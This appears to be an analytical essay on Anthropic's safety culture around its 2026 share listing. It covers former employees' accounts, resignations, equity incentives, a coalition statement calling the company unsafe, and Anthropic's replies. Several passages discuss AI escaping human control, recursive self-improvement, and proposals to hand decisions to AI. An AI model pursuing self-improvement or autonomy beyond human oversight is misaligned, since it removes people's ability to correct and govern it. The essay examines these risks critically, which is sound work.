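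On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic links its unusual governance to a commitment to AI "safety and responsibility". American courts often dismiss general statements like this as puffery, language too vague for an investor to rely on. People who have worked at Anthropic therefore provide better evidence about its culture.

Safety commentators care about the culture because Anthropic's charter and policies leave so much to the judgment of its directors and managers. Other employees also have to use their judgment. A researcher who sees something odd decides whether to mention it, and staff may have to decide whether to use their Class E stock to help the founders overrule the trust.

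### From forty people to more than 5,000

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes a junior job he held from October 2022 to May 2023, when about forty people worked on two cramped floors in San Francisco. He remembers someone saying at lunch that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and there was an awkward pause. After the company hired a sushi chef for an evening, a co-founder complained on Slack that it set the wrong tone, because they hadn't come to get rich.

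*Machine Gods* (Roose and Newton, 2026) describes an early Anthropic of fewer than 200 workers who obsessed over safety and treated business as an afterthought. But Vendrov, who worked there at the time, remembers learning by November 2022 that the company was pursuing "boring" uses such as automated customer support. The revenue would help it raise money for bigger models and more research. If he remembers correctly, Anthropic already planned to fund its way to the frontier through business while it was still small, so growth didn't corrupt an uncommercial laboratory.

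Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) excerpts a *Washington Post* investigation, which found that Anthropic put even applicants for back-office jobs through a "culture interview". One hiring manager texted an unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The manager was presumably joking, but a company that screens for belief will get staff who mostly agree with one another.

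Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, citing three former employees and two people familiar with the company. Some strain is to be expected, since Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees and those who joined when it had fewer than 200 would make up less than 4% of staff even if they had all stayed. But five sources are too few to establish how serious the strain is.

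A spokesperson answered Nolan by restating the "race to the top" and adding that "we remain true to our vision". That may well be true of the company's leaders, but the spokesperson didn't address the possibility that thousands of newer employees might care less about that vision.

Anthropic has studied its own workforce, mainly to learn how AI changes employment. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of the company's hiring, and that hiring managers increasingly valued autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. Recruits with those qualities might be more willing to object to a bad decision, but they may also notice fewer of them because they don't see most of the work. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their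 agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week.

### Why three researchers left

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, writing in his letter that "the world is in peril". Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, calls the reaction "a minor stir" and says he left to pursue a poetry degree. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks the company's sense of doom more often attracts talented people and gives them a purpose than drives them away.

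Jacob Coxon's resignation in early September got far more attention. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Newton counted 159 million views. Coxon left the AI industry and later spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters.

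Coxon was less harsh about his colleagues. According to State of AI, he joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and told *The Wall Street Journal* that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. His complaint was mostly about the race, and he was well placed to see how fast it was going because he had worked on pretraining at two competing laboratories. But he had spent less than nine months at Anthropic, and nothing in his account suggests that he saw how the board or the trust made decisions.

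Some people suspected a publicity stunt before the share sale, which Coxon denied. State of AI finds the theory implausible, since no bank selling a company's shares wants headlines about the company's researchers fearing extinction. It would also be odd for a publicity stunt to call the company irresponsible. Coxon also said that in the most aggressive scenarios, events could be out of control by the end of 2027. If they aren't, that should count a little against his sense of the timing, but it won't refute him, because he was describing the worst cases.

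Zarkesh gives the fullest account by a recent insider. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and left around the end of August 2026, partly because they no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. Zarkesh was most disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind. Zarkesh doesn't describe any such decision, so readers can't judge whether the standard was unreasonable.

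Zarkesh also criticises how Anthropic thinks about its competitors. In 凤凰网's summary of a *Business Insider* article, Zarkesh recalls describing the culture as a "hive mind" while working there, without realising that the company's distrust of its peers might be making enemies of important partners. Anthropic pushes the frontier largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, and Zarkesh worries that this gives the company a lasting reason to think badly of OpenAI and Altman, since a trustworthy rival would undermine the case for racing.

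That's a good argument about incentives, but the distrust could still be justified. Several co-founders had worked under Altman, and former employees told Nolan that these co-founders left partly because they didn't trust OpenAI's leadership with such a powerful technology. Some of the former employees said personal conflicts also played a part.

Zarkesh praises Anthropic's research, its altruistic recruits, its sacrifices for safety and Amodei's care for employees, and doesn't seem to be writing out of resentment. After leaving, Zarkesh became more doubtful during hundreds of conversations with people at other laboratories, in AI safety and in the media. Zarkesh takes this to mean that people inside Anthropic are missing something. They may be, but people also tend to move towards the views of those they talk to most, and Zarkesh was by then talking mostly to different people.

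### Room to disagree

The *Post* interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company's ethos, including current employees. It reports that Amodei leads partly through essays, long Slack memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". According to the article, people at the company treat several of his beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development.

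The belief in inevitability matters most for safety, because someone who is certain that superhuman AI will arrive anyway has little reason to support stopping, even after a frightening test result. An employee who left this year told the *Post* that colleagues thought about influence in a similar way: "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". This is close to Zarkesh's argument that altruism can justify staying ahead.

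Employees can evidently say that AI is dangerous. When Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, he also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" and was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. He still leads alignment science there. Newton, citing *The Washington Post*, notes that Hubinger had posted such warnings for years.

Hubinger's freedom to speak is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates bluntness from a senior researcher, but weaker evidence that it tolerates dissent, because the company was founded on the belief that AI is dangerous. In an internal memo in 2022, Amodei put the chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it at 20% to 30%, according to court records that the *Post* found. The memo is also some of the best evidence of his sincerity, since he was writing to his own staff long before Anthropic was selling shares to the public.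 A harder test would be whether Anthropic tolerated a current employee arguing in public that it should stop training larger models, which Hubinger did not do.

Vendrov's experience suggests that people could object freely without changing much. He doubted that the company's alignment research would work on more powerful systems. He found the leaders very responsive to criticism, but he couldn't win any of the arguments and concluded that he needed to work harder and find better evidence. The leaders may have been right. But if the better debater always wins and the leaders are very good debaters, a company can welcome criticism for years without changing.

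Employees have one recent promise to hold Amodei to. On the morning of the listing, he said Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". The passage the *Post* quotes includes no condition about rivals, so the promise is broader than the company's written policy. If he breaks it, his own researchers will probably know before METR does.

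### Who speaks, and who doesn't

Vendrov acknowledges that he wrote little down at the time, reconstructs the gist of conversations, and favours emotional moments partly because he can share them without violating the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Such agreements help explain why former employees talk so much about mood and so little about particular models, because the people who could describe a disputed release decision are the most likely to have agreements that cover it.

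The *Post*'s sources asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Nobody describes a case of retaliation in the passages that Slashdot reproduces, but the fear alone would keep some people quiet. Because of the anonymity, readers also can't tell whether the *Post* and *Fortune* spoke to the same people, so the two articles may be less independent than they look.

AI companies have given employees reasons to be careful about criticising them. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' vested shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after her report. That July Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said the company wouldn't enforce them against people raising safety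 concerns.

Piper has since reported from inside Anthropic, and Mowshowitz discussed her reporting in his post of October 27. He wrote there that Anthropic has built a "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture". Few people would dispute that the culture is strong compared with those of other AI companies. His judgment that it is still inadequate depends less on anything staff have said than on how hard he thinks the alignment problem is.

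Staff who speak well of Anthropic also face constraints. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why someone focused on AI safety would take a job helping to design Claude's character. He says he speaks only for himself, but he showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. There's no sign that they asked for changes, but most writers choose their words a little differently when a new employer will read the draft.

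The critics who gave their names are a tiny fraction of the people who have worked at Anthropic. "Not many people leave", Zarkesh writes. Low turnover could mean that employees trust the company, that they are waiting for their shares, or that the culture interview worked. Departure figures would help separate these explanations if Anthropic published them by team and length of service. A steady loss of experienced alignment researchers would be a bad sign even if the company overall kept nearly everyone.

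An anonymous survey would be better still. If a random sample of 100 employees all answered, it could estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share of staff who feel able to challenge a release. Interviews with a dozen people who chose to talk to a reporter can't provide that estimate. An outside body such as METR would need to run the survey, because staff who fear retaliation won't answer candidly if their employer runs it. The most useful question might be whether staff have ever kept a safety concern to themselves, and why.

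### What sudden wealth might do

The listing made many employees rich on paper. Someone who received $1 million of stock at February's valuation of $380 billion would have had almost $4 million at the offer price, before allowing for dilution. Nolan reports that the company's market value had fallen from about $1.76 trillion at the first day's close to nearer $1 trillion by November 28. At $1 trillion, the same stock would be worth about $2.6 million. An employee wondering whether to delay a model can now use the share price to estimate how much a bad week would reduce the value of their stock.

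Money that people can't yet spend probably makes them more cautious. Insiders often can't sell stock freely for several months after a listing. Technology companies also usually release employees' stock over about four years, and anyone who resigns early gives up the rest. On a typical schedule, Coxon would have lost nearly all of his Anthropic stock, and Zarkesh roughly half. Both resigned anyway, but the people who stayed because of the money aren't giving interviews about it.

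OpenAI's crisis offers some evidence for the cautious effect. When its staff threatened to leave in November 2023, many had been expecting to sell shares soon at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal had put that sale in doubt. Many also liked Altman and were angry that the board wouldn't explain itself, so nobody can say how much the money mattered. But financial interest and loyalty both gave them reason to oppose the board, and both might give Anthropic's staff reason to oppose the trust's directors if they blocked a valuable model.

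Once employees have sold some stock, they can be more independent. A researcher with $3 million in the bank doesn't need the next grant and can pay a lawyer. Many at Anthropic also seem to want money mainly to give it away. When Vendrov was joining, a recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, in a way that left him unsure whether the job depended on it. The $2 billion charge for matching donations suggests that staff give on a large scale, and some of the money could go to Anthropic's critics.

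Independence may not improve the culture, though, if the people who use it mostly leave. The employees most likely to give up unvested stock over a safety concern are also the most likely to raise that concern in a meeting. No public figures yet show whether these employees are leaving. The clearest test will come when staff can first sell their shares freely. If departures then rise much faster among safety researchers than among other staff, the listing will have given those researchers more freedom but left Anthropic with fewer people inclined to object.

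## The public statement against Anthropic and the replies to it

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers, writers and technology founders published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long. According to the signatories, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI might escape human control and give a few people too much power, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urge people to oppose its "reckless attempt to amass power", which they say it justifies by appealing to the greater good.

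Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #86*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that the center led the effort. In its press release, the center says more modestly that it "joined a rare coalition" in signing. So the signatories apparently endorsed a text that one organisation had prepared, which is less informative than if each had written their own reasons.

The statement's wording seems to have changed late. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes a different ending, which calls on people to "curb Anthropic's political influence". If that quotation comes from an earlier draft, the organisers dropped their most specific request. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and its co-founders Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre both signed the statement.

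### The five charges

The S-1 provides the most evidence on the charge that Anthropic is racing. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the center's further complaint that Anthropic pitches recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. Tegmark likewise puts "competitive advantage" in quotation marks. If the filing uses the phrase that way, that wording supports Mowshowitz's reading of the business plan better than the passages about danger do. The Future of Life Institute also cites the filing's disclosure that Claude writes more than 90% of its own code.

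The S-1 also supports the part of the charge about Anthropic's warnings. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a passage on page 28 about flaws in today's models passing into later ones and "compounding across successive versions of Claude models". But Anthropic also told investors that it does not intend to let Claude build frontier models without effective human supervision. The signatories don't say how much automation counts as "it". The charge is well supported if they mean AI doing most of the research, but not if they mean AI doing the research alone.

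The institute traces the race back to 2023, when a leaked investor presentation mentioned a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". This is weak evidence, because TechCrunch, which reported the leak, connected the phrase with Anthropic's constitutional AI method. In that method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, but people still design the next model.

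Tegmark describes the branding charge as one of "two faces", saying executives warn of extinction in public and boast to investors in private. The S-1 doesn't fit that description well, because it is public and contains both the warnings and the sales pitch. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the milder point in *AI #192* that the filing reveals how Anthropic's messaging to investors differs from its other rhetoric.

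Anthropic clearly uses safety to attract investors, but that is misleading only if the company is less safe than it claims. One example from outside the filing is awkward for the company. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic answered criticism in September partly by pointing to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the newspaper describes as setting out when to slow development. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down. The description may be the newspaper's own, but it suggests that the policy is still known for a commitment it no longer contains.

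The S-1 adds little about the weakened pledges. The word "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic published and CNN covered. It fits the November 10 amendment better, because Anthropic put its finding about accelerating research in a securities filing and apparently nowhere in its newsroom. In that amendment, though, Anthropic was admitting that the danger had grown, not weakening a pledge.

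The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Anthropic tells investors that it has argued for rules that could slow its own growth, but its leaked bill would have overridden much state law. Anthropic may have wanted regulation for good reasons and still written the bill to suit itself.

On the claim that Anthropic is amassing power, the S-1 is very good evidence about power inside the company, where seven founders control most general votes, but much weaker evidence that the company wants power over everyone else. Contracts for $900 billion of computing show how large Anthropic expects to become, but any company with the same forecasts might have signed them. The phrase "in the name of the greater good" is about motive, and former employees are a better source on that than the prospectus.

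### Who signed

The statement's website listed about ninety names on the day it went up. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal, and a former prime minister of Nepal. Several groups on the list usually argue with one another about AI.

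| Group | Some of the signatories | What people in the group generally want |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocates | Nate Soares, Max Tegmark, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US | To stop or greatly slow the development of superintelligence |
| Accelerationists | Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "e/acc" movement under the name Beff Jezos | To build AI as fast as possible |
| Open-source advocates | Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Matt White of the Open Intelligence Foundation | To keep capable models open to everyone |
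| AI ethicists | Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence | To reduce the harm AI already does |
| Authors and their representatives | Joanne Harris, Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild | Consent and payment when companies train AI on their work |

*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 signatories by the evening of November 19, and Hiscott and Hendrycks reported more than 1,000 five days later. Anyone can sign through a web form that requires a name and an email address but no title or affiliation, so the total mostly measures how widely the statement spread. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause collected more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading AI company paused.

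Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says in a comment that Constantin quotes that people in the coalition that signed the statement "disagree on almost everything" but all recognise the danger of a company that convinces itself its own dominance is good for everyone.

Agreement among opponents does rule out one explanation, that the signatories are all repeating their own faction's line. How much more it proves depends on whether they reached their views independently. Suppose each person is twice as likely to sign if the charges are true as if they are false. Ten people who investigated separately would then multiply the odds that the charges are true by

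2¹⁰ = 1,024

If all ten signatories trusted the same press release, their signatures together would multiply the odds by about two. Most of them probably relied on the same few public facts, including the February policy change, the leaked bill and the S-1, so the real multiplier is likely much closer to two than to a thousand.

They may also oppose Anthropic for different reasons. Verdon can object to "self-serving regulation" because he thinks Anthropic wants too many rules, and Soares can object because he thinks the rules it wants are too weak. Soares would be relieved if Anthropic stopped training new models, while Verdon would presumably be appalled. Aguirre wants the company to end its drive for recursive self-improvement immediately and push for laws that bind its competitors too. The statement does not demand this, and would probably have lost some signatories if it had.

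The coalition's agreement is therefore most useful on the charge of hypocrisy, which people can judge regardless of their views on AI's dangers. On the dangers themselves, the views of a few signatories who study them count for more than a Fields medallist's. These signatories include Geoffrey Irving, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Stephen Casper of Harvard. Irving wrote a well-known 2018 paper on AI safety with Amodei when both worked at OpenAI, and he also defends the trial pause described earlier. Aguirre writes that "most experts" think letting AI improve itself autonomously will mean losing control of it, but cites no survey.

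Some signatories have other reasons to dislike Anthropic. Wolf's company depends on open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor. Hendrycks has advised xAI on safety, for a salary of one dollar. Authors sued Anthropic over pirated books, and the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle. None of this makes the charges false, but it's another reason not to treat each of the thousand signatures as a separate assessment of Anthropic's safety.

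The introduction above the signatories' text acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and explains that the statement singles out Anthropic because the company "uniquely portrays itself" as a safety company. The signatories don't say that Anthropic is less safe than OpenAI, though readers could easily take the statement that way. Tegmark does make the comparison, calling Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies", but he speaks for himself there. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon thinks that organisations in general "converge to bringing it about faster", whatever their original goal.

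### Groups that stayed out

Hendrycks claims that some AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but would not sign it because they feared for their relationships or their funding. He doesn't name the groups, so readers can't ask them whether he has described their reasons correctly.

The fear he describes is plausible, because some of the money Anthropic's founders and staff plan to give away will presumably go to AI safety, and evaluators need the company's cooperation. Nobody from METR was among the names on the site at launch, but METR's staff have good reason not to campaign against a company they assess, whatever they think of it.

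But an organiser naturally likes to believe that groups that didn't sign were afraid to. A group might have told Hendrycks that it shared his worries, then declined because it thought the text was unfair or saw no use in a joint statement with accelerationists. People often refuse politely by agreeing with most of what they are asked to sign. Even if he is right about every group, private agreement that nobody will defend in public is poor evidence for anyone else.

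Mowshowitz, Scott Alexander and Nathan Calvin were not among the signatories at launch either, but the organisers may not have asked them to sign.

Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices on November 19 as its shares began trading. The shares closed that day 17% above the offer price.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, remarked that Anthropic does not speak for the safety community. He is right. Politicians who hear from one rich company that describes itself as careful may wrongly assume that its draft bill contains everything worried researchers want. Investors may likewise assume that the S-1's risk factors cover everything those researchers worry about. The Center for AI Safety does not speak for the safety community either, however many people sign its statement.

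### How Anthropic has answered its critics

Anthropic had already responded to several of these charges when other people made them. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, a spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The first claim could be true even if the whole industry's safeguards are inadequate. Being open about the risks doesn't answer the charge of racing, because the signatories object that Anthropic warns of the risks and races anyway.

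Amodei's October reply to Calvin is more useful. He wrote that many of the things Calvin criticised followed from the company's "basic theory of change", the race to the top. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei also seemed to think that even the mistakes he admitted did not show bad judgment overall, since the right number of errors is not zero. Amodei is defending a deliberate strategy that includes much of what the signatories condemn, so more evidence that Anthropic is accelerating won't settle the disagreement.

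He also told Calvin that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society". That is gracious of a chief executive, but welcoming criticism doesn't limit anyone's power. Critics would learn more from how Anthropic responds when a legislature proposes a limit it dislikes.

A week after the statement, Amodei faced almost the opposite accusation, that he wanted to hand power to machines. Axios had reported that some people inside Anthropic think sufficiently advanced AI should eventually take over some decisions from humanity. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his reply that it is "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security.

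Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, confirms that this matches Amodei's public record. The closest he found to a contrary statement was a slide in a 2023 presentation about the Responsible Scaling Policy, and he doubts that it received full corporate approval. He calls Axios's framing uncharitable because anyone who uses an AI agent already leaves some decisions to it. He also thinks the "top AI executives" behind the criticism largely represent a line that often comes from OpenAI.

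### "Best given the alternatives"

Mowshowitz is hard to place on either side of the argument over the statement. In October he called Anthropic "a frustrating company" that sometimes makes real sacrifices to take bold stands and at other times does things he finds "deeply disappointing". He wrote that it makes very good models, and that this too "is not entirely a good thing". He was leaving for a holiday in Las Vegas on the day of the listing, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covered it in two joking sentences.

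He concludes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still not good enough. The signatories and Anthropic's spokesperson are mostly using different standards, and he accepts both. To him, Anthropic looks fairly good compared with its rivals but not compared with what he thinks the problem requires. Someone who believes that careful engineering will be enough can reasonably judge Anthropic only against its rivals, so the dispute over the company keeps turning into a dispute over how hard alignment is.

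He disagrees with the signatories about what Anthropic is trying to do. They say it is trying to amass power, and other critics say it plans to hand power to AI. His own view is that "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks most leaders of AI companies know that people don't want AI in charge, have no better arrangement to offer, and talk vaguely about democracy, hoping somebody will work it out later, perhaps with the help of wiser AI. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence in the first place.

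Amodei's reply to Axios fits this description. He rules out an outcome but doesn't explain how "legitimate democratic processes" would let voters or legislators control a system that understands every subject better than they do. Hubinger admitted in September that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Mowshowitz is pointing to a political problem that would remain even if Hubinger's team solved that technical one.

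If he is right, the charge of seeking power leaves out part of the danger, because more modest founders could still build a system that nobody knows how to govern. But the signatories can justify their concern about power without proving grand ambition, since whoever controls the most capable AI would have a great deal of power whether or not they had planned to.

Critics also disagree about what to do with a company that is better than its rivals and still dangerous. CA23's long critique, which appeared eleven days after the statement, ends by suggesting how Anthropic and its individual employees could improve the company's effect on the world, which assumes that insiders can still change the company. The signatories ask the public to reject Anthropic's bid for power, but they offer its employees no advice. If customers left in response, many would probably go to OpenAI or Google, which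 would weaken Anthropic without slowing AI much. A law that bound every developer would avoid that problem, but Soares and Verdon would be unlikely to agree on one.
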